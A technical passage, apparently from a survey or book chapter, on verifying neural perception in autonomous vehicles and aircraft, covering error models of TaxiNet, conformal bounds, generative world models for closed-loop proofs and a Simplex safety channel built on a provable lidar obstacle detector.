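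Sun and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the ellipsoids miss, but it contains a term proportional to √(p/N), where p is the number of network parameters and N is the number of training examples. The bound is useful only if the examples far outnumber the parameters, so the test result is better evidence. For a camera that takes 60 pictures a second, even a 0.2% miss rate would mean a miss about every eight seconds if misses were independent.

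Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply the idea to a car that follows another car. YOLOv8n and LaneNet estimate the distance to the car ahead and the position in the lane. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, then turns each estimate into a spread of possible true states. The software gives the controller the riskiest of these states instead of the original estimate.

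Their theorem guarantees safety under two main assumptions. The set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second assumption is reasonable for following distance, because braking that is hard enough at 10 metres is also hard enough at 20. It is harder to satisfy for steering. A car near the right edge of its lane has to steer left, but the same steering could take a car near the left edge out of the lane.

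The tests combined three roads, six weather settings and three controllers in the CARLA simulator, for a total of 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but only in the nine clear-weather scenarios with the real networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe (73%), and the car took only 2.8% longer on average. In the 12 scenarios that still failed, Miao and colleagues found that the true state had fallen outside the set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction made all 15 bad-weather scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third.

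### Turning an error table into a Markov chain

A set-valued contract treats a common small error and a rare large one alike. If the set has to include the rare errors, it may be too large for any safety proof to succeed. A probabilistic model includes how often each error occurs and gives the probability of an accident instead of a yes or no on safety.

Păsăreanu and colleagues built such a model of TaxiNet from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network reports each state when another is true. This is the table for heading, from 11,108 images:

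| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages are used as the probabilities of each report. Combined with the controller and the simplified aircraft model, they form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. PRISM, the model checker from the taxiing analysis, can then calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway or breaking the heading limit within a given number of steps.

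This version of the model divides the taxiway into five strips, and the aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight. In the first step, the estimates lead the controller to turn right by mistake 26.6% of the time, which puts the aircraft to the right of the line and heading right. In that state, 3.7% of the estimates lead to a second right turn, which breaks the heading limit. The probability of this sequence is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, and one calculation over 30 steps took it less than 0.1 seconds.

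The percentages are estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used FACT, a tool that takes the raw counts and computes a confidence interval for the final probability. This was much slower, and FACT could not get beyond four steps in two hours. Even to reach four, they had to leave out every type of error that never occurred in the data, although such errors may still be possible. For example, the network never reported "right" in 2,101 images with a left heading, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. Leaving such errors out made very little difference in the one shorter calculation where they could compare the results.

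The data also include few images from where the aircraft is in most danger, with only 398 from the far left strip compared with 4,084 from the middle one. TaxiNet identified the strip correctly in only 25% of the far left images and reported the middle strip in 38%. Păsăreanu and colleagues think the network does best near the line because most of its training images came from there.

They also tried a runtime check based on neuron values that tend to occur with errors, which rejected 17.9% of the images. On the rest, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, and the calculated probability of an accident fell. After a rejection, the aircraft takes another picture, and in the published model it gives up after ten rejections in a row.

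### One environment at a time

A single table averages over every condition in the data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. Heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright light and 53.87% in the dark. When the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight, TaxiNet classified both position and heading correctly for 964 bright images and 499 dark ones. It classified the position correctly but the heading as left for another 44 bright images and 621 dark ones.

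The method builds a separate Markov chain for each condition. A scenario is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. A table A and a list b summarise each scenario. A gives the probability of getting from each starting state to each final state without an accident, and b gives the probability of an accident from each starting state. For two scenarios in a row, the accident probabilities are

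b₁ + A₁b₂,

since the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. Engineers compute each summary once, which took about 80 seconds for both TaxiNet scenarios, and can then combine them in any order.

These are the results for an aircraft that starts on the line and pointing straight with a probability of at least 90%, and otherwise starts in the worst possible state:

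| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

The last row uses one table for all the images, as the 2023 study did. This assumes that the light on the taxiway can change at random from one image to the next. The result is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

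Often nobody knows the order of conditions in advance, so the method includes a rule for arbitrary sequences. Engineers look for a condition φ on the aircraft's possible starting states and a limit ε. From any start that meets φ, each scenario must cause an accident with probability at most ε, and the aircraft that survive must again meet φ. Then the probability of an accident over k scenarios, in any order, is at most

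1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For bright scenarios alone, the rule holds with ε = 0.01, so the probability of an accident in ten consecutive scenarios is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the paper uses ε = 0.306, and the upper bound for five scenarios is 84%. These figures come from a very coarse model, and the paper advises readers not to take them literally.

In a second example, a simulated model racing car uses lidar, and the conditions are left turns, right turns and straights instead of kinds of weather. The probability of an accident was up to 33.8% over four left turns, compared with 6.9% over four right turns. A designer could therefore allow the car on clockwise circuits before anticlockwise ones. However, the method covers only conditions that someone has listed and collected data for, and it treats the measured error rates as exact.

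### Testing the model in a new environment

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) addresses both problems. It replaces each probability in the Markov chain with a confidence interval. For example, if perception gave the right answer in 90 of 100 images of some state, the 95% interval is about 0.82 to 0.95. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of safe operation that the intervals allow. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, the vehicle is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

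This guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at the same time. The published algorithm widens them to allow for the number of possible estimates in each state, but not for the number of states. The running example, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, has about 1,000 states. To get a guarantee about the whole model, engineers would have to widen the intervals further or accept lower overall confidence.

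When the vehicle moves to a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect a second data set there. For each state, they use it to calculate the probability that the new error rates fall within the old intervals. Suppose that in one state perception is either right or wrong, the old interval for its accuracy is 0.82 to 0.95, and it is right in 45 of 50 new images. If all accuracies were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true accuracy lies in that interval is about 88%. The old safety result then carries over with that confidence for this state.

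However, the test measures similarity rather than safety. If perception were right in 49 of the 50 new images, the same calculation would give only about 27%, because a rate above 0.95 is also outside the interval. A low score means that the old proof may not apply, not that the new environment is more dangerous.

Peper and colleagues summarize the whole system with the median score over all states. The lowest score would be more cautious, but states with little data tend to determine it. In their two simulated case studies, the median clearly separated familiar environments from changed ones. This makes it useful for detecting changed environments, but it is a weak guarantee because almost half the states could score lower, possibly including the most dangerous ones. Their theorem about new environments applies to the lowest score.

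### Error bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives an error bound that holds for a stated share of new images, whatever the distribution of the errors. Yang and Pavone used it for their keypoint circles. Suppose engineers run the network on 999 images with known distances to a pedestrian and sort the errors by size. If the next image is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th, so it has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th smallest recorded error. If that recorded error is 1.8 metres, the next estimate has at least a 99% chance of meeting the 2-metre contract.

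For n calibration images and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the kth smallest recorded error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is greater than n, the method gives no finite bound, so 99.99% coverage needs at least 9,999 calibration images.

"Of the same kind" means exchangeable. The keypoint circles also require exchangeability, which frames of a single video typically lack. Independent images from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but calibration images from summer are not exchangeable with images from a later winter drive.

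The 99% coverage is also an average over all images. If 1% of the images show the road at night, the bound can fail on every night image and still hold for 99% overall. Engineers can calibrate separately for night and day, as with the scenarios above, but then they need enough images of each.

A braking car also needs an error bound that holds for the whole approach, not just one frame. One solution is to treat each recorded drive as one item and score it by its largest error. With 99 drives, the 95th smallest score bounds every error in a new drive with 95% probability. Drives on different days are much closer to exchangeable than the frames within one drive. But the new drive must use the same controller, because a different one would take the car to different places and produce different images.

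### What thousands of frames without an error establish

Suppose a network meets its contract in all 3,000 independent test frames. If it had probability p of violating the contract in each frame, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.001. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.001 per frame, as the 3/n rule from the discussion of missed bends gives. At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a violation rate at this bound would mean about 36 violations an hour.

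Engineers need about 108,000 independent frames without a violation to bring the bound down to one violation an hour, and 108 million to bring it down to one in 1,000 hours. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser bound for such rare events. For 3,000 frames without a violation, its upper bound is 2.2%, or about 800 violations an hour. The contract studies needed the inequality only to show that most outputs conform.

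Real frames are rarely independent, which makes even these bounds too optimistic. At 10 frames a second, 3,000 frames are five minutes of driving. If they come from 30 ten-second drives, each on one road in one kind of light, they may carry little more information than 30 independent observations. Thirty drives without a violation show only that fewer than about 10% of such drives contain one.

Correlation also changes how dangerous a given rate is. The car in the braking example can fail to detect the pedestrian in three frames and still stop in time if it reacts to the fourth. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a miss, the probability of four misses in a row would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If the cause is dark clothing or a low sun, a miss in the first frame makes misses in the next three likely, and the probability could be close to 1%. 36 separate violations an hour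 might do no harm, but 36 in a row would leave a car travelling at 15 metres per second without a reliable estimate for 54 metres.

The Markov models of TaxiNet assume that errors are independent once the true state and lighting are known. This assumption greatly affects the estimated chance of reaching the ten-rejection limit. If each picture had an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row would have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But pictures taken a moment apart from nearly the same place look almost identical, so if the network rejects one, it will probably reject the next for the same reason.

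None of these calculations holds if images from the road differ from the test data, a problem known as distribution shift. Li and colleagues and Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their results assume a fixed distribution of images. Suppose 1% of the frames on the road show something the test data never included, such as wet snow on the lens. The 3,000 test frames give no information about how the network handles those frames, so in the worst case it fails on all of them. The bound then rises from 36 violations an hour to nearly 400, and a million more test frames of the old kind would only lower it to about 360.

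## Replacing the camera with a model that can be analysed

The error models in the last section replace the camera and the perception network together, so the proof doesn't cover the network. Engineers can also keep the network and replace only the camera. They train a second network, the generator, which takes the vehicle's state and a few numbers representing the rest of the scene, and outputs an image. A verifier can then analyse the perception network, the controller and the vehicle's motion, leaving only the camera unverified.

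### One function from this state to the next

Let s be the vehicle's state, z the extra numbers, g the generator, N the perception network, C the controller and D the equations of motion. One step of the loop is

s′ = D(s, C(N(g(s, z)))).

Take a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its state is the distance d and its speed v. The generator draws the view at distance d, the network estimates the distance from that picture, and the controller turns the estimate and the car's true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. After 0.05 seconds the state is

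d′ = d − 0.05v and v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u).

The function's inputs are d, v and z. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has over a thousand values, but it exists only inside the function, so a range for d is enough to specify "an image with a car 20 metres ahead" without defining it in pixels.

Katz, Corso and colleagues introduced this idea for the taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). Their generator came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They trained the GAN on 10,000 runway pictures from a flight simulator, shrunk to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. Because verifiers handled simple layers better, they then trained a simpler network to imitate the generator. They proved that, with generated images, the aircraft stays on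 the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small.

Their method lost precision in two places. It calculated a range of steering commands for each small cell of states, then combined commands and states as if they were independent, and it rounded the result up to whole cells after every step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, put the equations of motion into the same function as the networks and chained several steps before rounding. In the taxiing example, the region where the aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 240.

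Cai and colleagues also introduced a braking benchmark with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into 100 by 100 cells. Each cell is 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second, and rounding to whole cells makes the analysis much less precise. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres in a step. If it starts at the near edge of its cell, it crosses into the next one, and after rounding it could be anywhere in that cell, again at 0.3 metres per second. In the analysis, a hundred such steps bring it to the obstacle. With rounding after every step, they could not prove a single cell safe. Chaining two steps before rounding gave 384 safe cells, and chaining three gave 2,669. Simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided.

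A controller that issued five braking commands a second was easier to verify than one that issued 20. Only 3.5% of cells stayed unresolved, because the car moves further between roundings. However, simulations showed 4.4% more unsafe cells, so the number of proved cells is a poor measure of how well a controller drives.

### Giving the generator physical inputs

A GAN's extra inputs are random noise with no physical meaning, so a range of noise values doesn't correspond to a clear range of conditions. Cai and colleagues trained their grey-image generator with four noise values drawn from a standard normal distribution, but verified only values between −0.01 and 0.01. The chance that four random draws all fall in that range is about four in a billion, so the proof covers little more than one image per state.

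Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the noise with physical quantities. A world model is a network that learns to generate what a system would observe in its environment. Theirs, for colour images of the braking scene, takes the state and the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state passes through one linear layer and three upsampling stages, which build a 32 by 32 picture. The sun's altitude z enters near the end, where it rescales and shifts each feature map h:

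h becomes (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z), where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant.

This ties the geometry to the state and lets the sun determine the appearance. It probably limits how well the model can draw shadows that move across the road, because z can strengthen or weaken a feature map but can't shift anything within it.

They chose every operation so that existing verifiers could bound it. For example, they used batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, which divides by a number that depends on the image, because verifiers bound such divisions loosely. The only unusual operation is the product of γ(z) and h. Suppose a factor p is at least p₀ and h is at least h₀. Since (p − p₀)(h − h₀) can't be negative,

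p·h ≥ p₀·h + h₀·p − p₀·h₀.

The right-hand side is linear in p and h, which is the form verifiers need. Three similar inequalities complete the bounds.

The model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds on 150 drives from the CARLA simulator. The sun stays fixed during each drive, but the proof covers any change in its altitude between frames. This includes no change at all, so the proof is harder and its conclusion stronger than necessary. The proof doesn't cover rain, a dirty lens or a change in the other car's colour, because the model doesn't take them as inputs.

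### Resolving the braking benchmark

Akinwande and colleagues run a sequence of analyses on each cell, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Falsification** simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and image conditions. One confirmed crash marks the whole cell as unsafe.
2. **Forward analysis** bounds distance and speed step by step for up to 11.9 seconds. The cell is safe if the upper limit on speed reaches zero while the lower limit on distance is still positive. If the bounds are too loose, the tool tunes them and splits the cell, usually into at most 36 pieces.
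3. **Symbolic analysis** chains several steps into one function, as Cai and colleagues did.
4. **Backward analysis** starts from the collision and works out which earlier states could lead to it. The cell is safe if the forward bounds at some intermediate step contain none of them.

| Images and generator | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
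| Grey, same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The complete result on grey images uses the older GAN with its tiny noise range, so it is due to the sequence of analyses rather than the world model. Backward analysis settled 3,774 of the safe cells and forward analysis 2,759, including those that needed tuning or splitting. Symbolic analysis settled three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why it contributes so little. The whole run took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on cells that the earlier method had not settled.

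Most of the crashes don't reveal a fault in the network. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. From roughly 32% of the grid, no controller could avoid the collision.

With colour images, the procedure settled over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. It had not yet reached 1,822 of the 1,825 cells that remained open, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Cai and colleagues had analysed a colour version only at ten commands a second. At 20 commands a second, the verification problem with their colour GAN did not fit into the memory of an H100 graphics card. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their proofs are sound against rounding errors in the bounding software.

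### The price of a more accurate network

The colour result also depends on a change to the perception network. The original benchmark estimates distance with a network that uses self-attention, which verifiers still bound poorly, so Akinwande and colleagues substituted a convolutional one. They then gave three networks about 10 GPU-hours each, starting from the same block of 100 cells:

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
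|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

The two small networks are equally accurate, so attention alone roughly halved the number of proofs. Increasing the network's size reduced the number much more, but it also cut the error by more than half. In this simple scene the easily proved network is probably accurate enough, since a car at 10 metres per second travels half a metre between frames anyway. On a real road the small network might miss things that the large one detects, and engineers would have to choose between a more accurate network and one they can prove more about.

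### One image per state

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the noise inputs, so their generator maps each state to exactly one image. They argue that noise helps a GAN produce varied images, whereas verification requires the specific image for each state. On four simulated tasks, including braking, the verifier calculated sets of states that were 2 to 637 times smaller than with a GAN.

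Part of that gain comes from leaving out variation between images. A deterministic model produces only one image for each state, so the proof doesn't cover changes in lighting, weather, road surface or the appearance of the car ahead. If the generator only produces noon scenes, the proof can succeed even though the controller brakes too late at dusk. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may perform poorly with large lighting variations and cluttered backgrounds. The approach suits places where the view hardly changes, such as an indoor test track with fixed lamps.

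*Abstract Rendering* (2025) represents a scene with Gaussian splats instead of a neural generator. The splats are coloured, semi-transparent blobs, and software fits a large number of them to photographs. The method then calculates lower and upper bounds for every pixel over a range of camera positions. The bounds become loose when the algorithm can't determine which blob is in front.

### When a proof about generated images carries over

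All these proofs hold for the generated images, and no theorem connects those images to the ones a real camera would produce. The braking benchmark has two such gaps, one between the world model and the simulator it imitates, and another between that simulator and a real road.

The proof still holds with the real camera if, in every state the car reaches, the network responds to the real image with a command it could also give for a generated image with some permitted z. Every real step is then one the verifier covered, even if the generated images don't match the real ones exactly. The generator and the network together define a perception contract, as described in the last section, and engineers still have to test whether the real system conforms to it. A deterministic generator permits only one command per state. Real images will rarely lead to exactly that command, so the proof needs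 an added margin for error.

Similar pixels are weak evidence of conformance. The colour world model reproduced new simulator frames with a typical error of 0.118 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for the GAN. This comparison favours the world model, which received each frame's sun altitude and had trained on drives from the same collection. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) proves that similar pixels guarantee similar outputs if the difference is within the range for which the network is provably robust. Robustness proofs typically cover a few brightness steps out of 255, and the world model's error is about 30.

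Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao ask whether each generated image has a similar real one. This is useful in testing, where a failure on an impossible image wastes an engineer's time. But a proof needs each real image to have a similar generated one. A generator that always drew the same realistic image would not meet this requirement. Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image their generator could produce. This exposed a faulty generator that seemed to draw only the stretches of runway between the dashes of the centre line.

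Comparing the network's outputs comes closer to what the proof needs. Geng and colleagues train their generator to match both the real images and the actions the controller takes on them. In an earlier version of the paper, this second goal reduced a 95% bound on the deviation between real and predicted trajectories by 9% to 24%. But the generator is then fitted to one controller, so engineers who retrain the controller may have to retrain the generator too. Akinwande and colleagues deliberately fit their generator to images alone.

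A network's outputs on a real image and its simulated copy can also agree for different reasons. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,126 real driving images with simulated copies and identifies the image regions that determined each network's output. Agreement in outputs was only weakly correlated with agreement in these regions. In one pair, adjusting the simulated image to match a road-area network's output cut the disagreement in output by 74% but made the decisive regions 16% less alike. The reasons don't affect the proof as long as the commands agree. They matter because engineers can compare only a finite number of images, and agreement that depends on the wrong part of the image is less likely to hold on other roads. The method for finding decisive regions is noisy, so low agreement between regions justifies a closer look but doesn't establish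 a fault.

The earlier version of Geng and colleagues' paper came closest to a guarantee about the original system. Its method ran the controller with both the original and the generated images, used conformal prediction to bound the largest deviation between the two trajectories, and widened the verified set by that bound. The result holds with 95% probability for new runs from the same distribution of starting states. This widening reduced the share of successful starting cells that the method could verify from 96% to 94% for a car climbing a hill, and from 85% to 13% for a pole balanced on a cart, where small errors grow quickly. The "real" images in these tests came from a simulator.

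## A verified obstacle detector beside the neural one

Proofs about generated images, like those about feature sets and error models, depend on an assumption about how a network responds to real images. Engineers can rely much less on this assumption if they let the network drive unverified and add a safety channel, a small verified component that runs beside the neural system and can override it.

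### The Simplex architecture

This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed for control systems. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that it has verified. The fast program runs first, but it can only rearrange the items, not add, delete or change any. A short verified check then confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

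No such check exists for a steering command, because nobody can quickly tell whether it is the right one. Sha instead checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. The system rejects the command if recovery would be impossible and otherwise accepts it, even though a better one may exist. The Boeing 777 uses a similar design. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the older and simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

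*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car with dual controls, and identifies the switching logic as the main difficulty. If the system switches too late, the simple controller can't recover, but if it switches too early, the capable controller is hardly ever used. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two examples, a pole balanced on a rotating arm and a small rover. For the pole, they estimated a set of states from which the safe controller always restores balance, and the monitor uses the set's boundary to decide when to switch. For the rover, nobody could write equations that cover every dangerous situation, so they used a safety envelope, which can limit quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles.

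A monitor of this kind needs accurate information about its surroundings. If it relies on a camera network that has missed a pedestrian, the road appears clear and nothing triggers the monitor to take over. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues therefore looked for an obstacle detector that they could verify. Their *Perception Simplex* (2022) then built a complete safety channel around it. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the design to air taxis.

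The focus on missed obstacles came from four fatal crashes under automated control that had public investigation reports. The system failed to detect a truck in one crash, a white semi-trailer in another, and a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a barrier) in a third. In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.

### What avoiding a collision requires

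A neural perception system outputs each object's class, dimensions and speed, and often a predicted path. Bansal and colleagues argue that avoiding collisions requires much less information.

They first argue that a planner can avoid collisions without knowing the class of each obstacle. A car avoids a collision if it always stays outside every region of road that an obstacle occupies, which is the same as staying outside the union of those regions. A map of that union therefore gives the planner enough information, whether a region contains a cow or a concrete block.

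An obstacle's height matters only if the car can pass underneath, as with an overhead sign. For all other obstacles, a view from above is enough.

Distance does matter, but as in the earlier braking example, only overestimates are dangerous, so they need a strict limit that the braking calculation can allow for. Underestimates are acceptable, so the detector can ignore anything completely hidden behind another obstacle, such as traffic behind a wall, since a car that stops before the wall can't hit the traffic.

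The last requirement is the obstacle's extent. Bansal and colleagues draw a circle around the sensor through the obstacle's nearest point and replace the obstacle with a line segment that touches the circle there. The car must not cross this segment. In their tests, a detection counts if it covers at least 75% of the segment and overestimates the distance by no more than 10 centimetres plus 5%.

This argument holds if the goal is to avoid every object, but a car should not always do that. Steam from a manhole and large plastic bags can reflect lidar beams, and a detector that doesn't classify objects may report either as an obstacle. If the car brakes hard for one of them, it risks a serious collision with the vehicle behind to avoid a harmless one.

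The map of occupied road also has to be right for the next few seconds, and predicting it may depend on the obstacle's class. A pedestrian standing at the kerb has much the same shape as a post but, unlike a post, might step out. Suppose the pedestrian is 1 metre from the car's path and steps out at 2 metres per second, reaching the path half a second later. The car from the earlier braking example needs 15 metres to stop, so if it is 10 metres away when the pedestrian moves, it can't avoid them even if the detector works perfectly. It would have had to slow down earlier, in case the pedestrian stepped out.

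Bansal and colleagues accept that object classes help with prediction and planning manoeuvres. They also note that if the safety channel can't measure speeds reliably, it has to assume a high speed for every obstacle. The car would then have to treat every post near the road as something that might suddenly move into its path.

### Separating obstacles from the road

They chose depth clustering, a lidar algorithm from Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss's *Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans*. It uses only geometry and involves no training. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, for example 64, and records one column of distances in each direction. Together, the columns form a range image.

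Its central step is to remove the ground. In each column, the algorithm calculates the slope between every pair of neighbouring points. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and suddenly increases at the foot of an obstacle. The algorithm assumes that the lowest point is on the ground and works upwards, labelling points as ground until the slope changes by more than a threshold. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss set the threshold at 5 degrees, and Bansal and colleagues set it at 10. A further step groups the remaining points into objects.

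For example, a lidar might be mounted 2 metres above a flat road, 20 metres from a box with a vertical front. One beam hits the road at 18 metres, and the next beam up hits the box 0.1 metres above the road. The line between these points rises 0.1 metres over 2 metres, a slope of about 3 degrees, which is below the threshold and could be a slight rise in the road. The beam above that hits the box at a height of 0.42 metres, directly above the previous point, so the slope is now 90 degrees and the algorithm reports an obstacle. If the box were only 0.3 metres tall, this beam would pass over it and the algorithm would treat the box as road.

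### The detectability condition

Bansal and colleagues prove that this example is typical. For an obstacle with a vertical front on flat ground, the algorithm detects it at a given distance exactly when one of two conditions holds:

- at least two beams in a column hit the obstacle;
- only one beam hits it, but the slope from the last ground point exceeds the threshold.

Two beams are always enough. If the slope to the lower point is α degrees, the slope changes by α at that point and by 90 − α at the next, so at least one change is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold.

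The proof assumes three constraints:

- **Returns:** every beam that hits something solid within range comes back strongly enough for the sensor to record it. Dust, smoke, fog and rain can violate this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- **Width:** the obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it. For the lidar in their tests on real data, this means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
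- **Ground:** at least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. With the same lidar, this rules out anything closer than 6.7 metres, where a car would need extra sensors mounted lower down.

Bansal and colleagues extend the result to sloping obstacles, obstacles with a gap underneath, changes in the slope of the road, and small errors in measured distance. The detector can still miss an obstacle that slopes more gently than the threshold, such as a low ramp.

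The gap between neighbouring beams grows in proportion to distance, so the height an obstacle needs in order to catch two beams grows too. The exact minimum height rises and falls as individual beams move on and off the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above this jagged curve, which gives a condition that is easy to use. The algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

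y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and on the algorithm's settings. A low k means that the sensor can reliably detect small obstacles far away.

The theorem covers only the removal of the ground, not the later steps that group points into objects and reduce false alarms. A fault in those steps could lose an obstacle that the ground step had found. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss also smooth the slopes and let the ground label spread sideways between columns, but the theorem includes neither operation. The proof also does not rule out bugs in the software.

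A test on recorded data can reveal some of these problems. Bansal and colleagues ran the detector on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of sensor recordings from real roads:

| Step | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Labelled in the 16 scenes | 98,224 |
| Far enough away to meet the ground constraint | 93,030 |
| At risk of collision with the car | 7,565 |
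| Confirmed automatically as detected | 7,402 |
| Left for inspection by hand | 163 |
| Real misses after inspection | 0 |

In 153 of the 163 doubtful cases, the label was judged to be larger than the object or in the wrong place. In the other ten, the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes in consecutive frames.

This result is encouraging, but frames from the same scene are not independent. If each scene counts as one observation, 16 scenes without a miss show only that fewer than about 17% of such scenes contain a miss. The theorem is stronger evidence. For this lidar, the exact minimum height was below 0.5 metres everywhere within its 75-metre range, so Bansal and colleagues did not expect misses. The test counted only missed obstacles, so it doesn't show how often the detector reports obstacles that aren't there.

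### From obstacle height to safe speed

The detectability condition turns a rule about obstacles into a speed limit. Suppose k is 0.005 and b is 0.05 metres, and the car must never hit a stationary obstacle 0.5 metres tall. The condition holds up to a distance of

x = (0.5 − 0.05)/0.005 = 90 metres,

provided that the lidar's own range is at least as long. The car must be able to stop within that distance. With a reaction time L and a braking deceleration a, a car at speed v needs vL metres before the brakes act and v²/2a metres afterwards. Setting the total equal to the available distance D gives the highest safe speed:

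v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is √(9 + 1,080) − 3 = 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. As a check, a car at this speed travels 15 metres before it brakes and 75 metres while braking, a total of 90 metres.

Lower obstacles reduce the limit quickly:

| Lowest obstacle to avoid | Guaranteed range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
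| 0.5 m | 90 m | 108 km/h |
| 0.3 m | 50 m | 78 km/h |
| 0.2 m | 30 m | 58 km/h |
| 0.1 m | 10 m | 30 km/h |

The condition guarantees nothing, at any distance, for obstacles 5 centimetres tall or shorter, so someone has to set the minimum height of obstacle that the car must be able to avoid. Bansal and colleagues expect safety standards to do this. Engineers can also use the calculation in reverse to choose a sensor. To avoid a 0.2-metre obstacle at 108 km/h, the car would need k to be about 0.0017, which would require beams roughly a third as far apart.

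These speeds include no margin for error. The tests allow the detector to overestimate distance by 10 centimetres plus 5%, which is 4.6 metres at 90 metres. Subtracting this error from the range lowers the limit from 108 to about 105 km/h.

### When the safety channel brakes

In Perception Simplex, the neural system is version 5.0 of Baidu's Apollo, and the safety channel is depth clustering plus a short decision rule. Each time either system updates its list of obstacles, the rule goes through the safety channel's list:

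1. If the neural system's detections cover the obstacle well enough, by the minimal requirements above, the rule moves on to the next one.
2. If they don't, the rule works out where the obstacle could be during the time the car needs to stop, given its position, speed and greatest possible acceleration.
3. If that region overlaps the car's planned path at the same moment, the car brakes.

The safety channel also limits the car's speed. Bansal and colleagues prove that if the constraints on the lidar hold and the car stays below the calculated limit, it never hits a stationary obstacle of the required height that the neural system has missed. The result doesn't depend on why the network missed the obstacle or on how many parameters the network has. Because the safety channel doesn't use the network's features, the result also covers misses where those features look ordinary, which monitors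 on feature vectors fail to detect.

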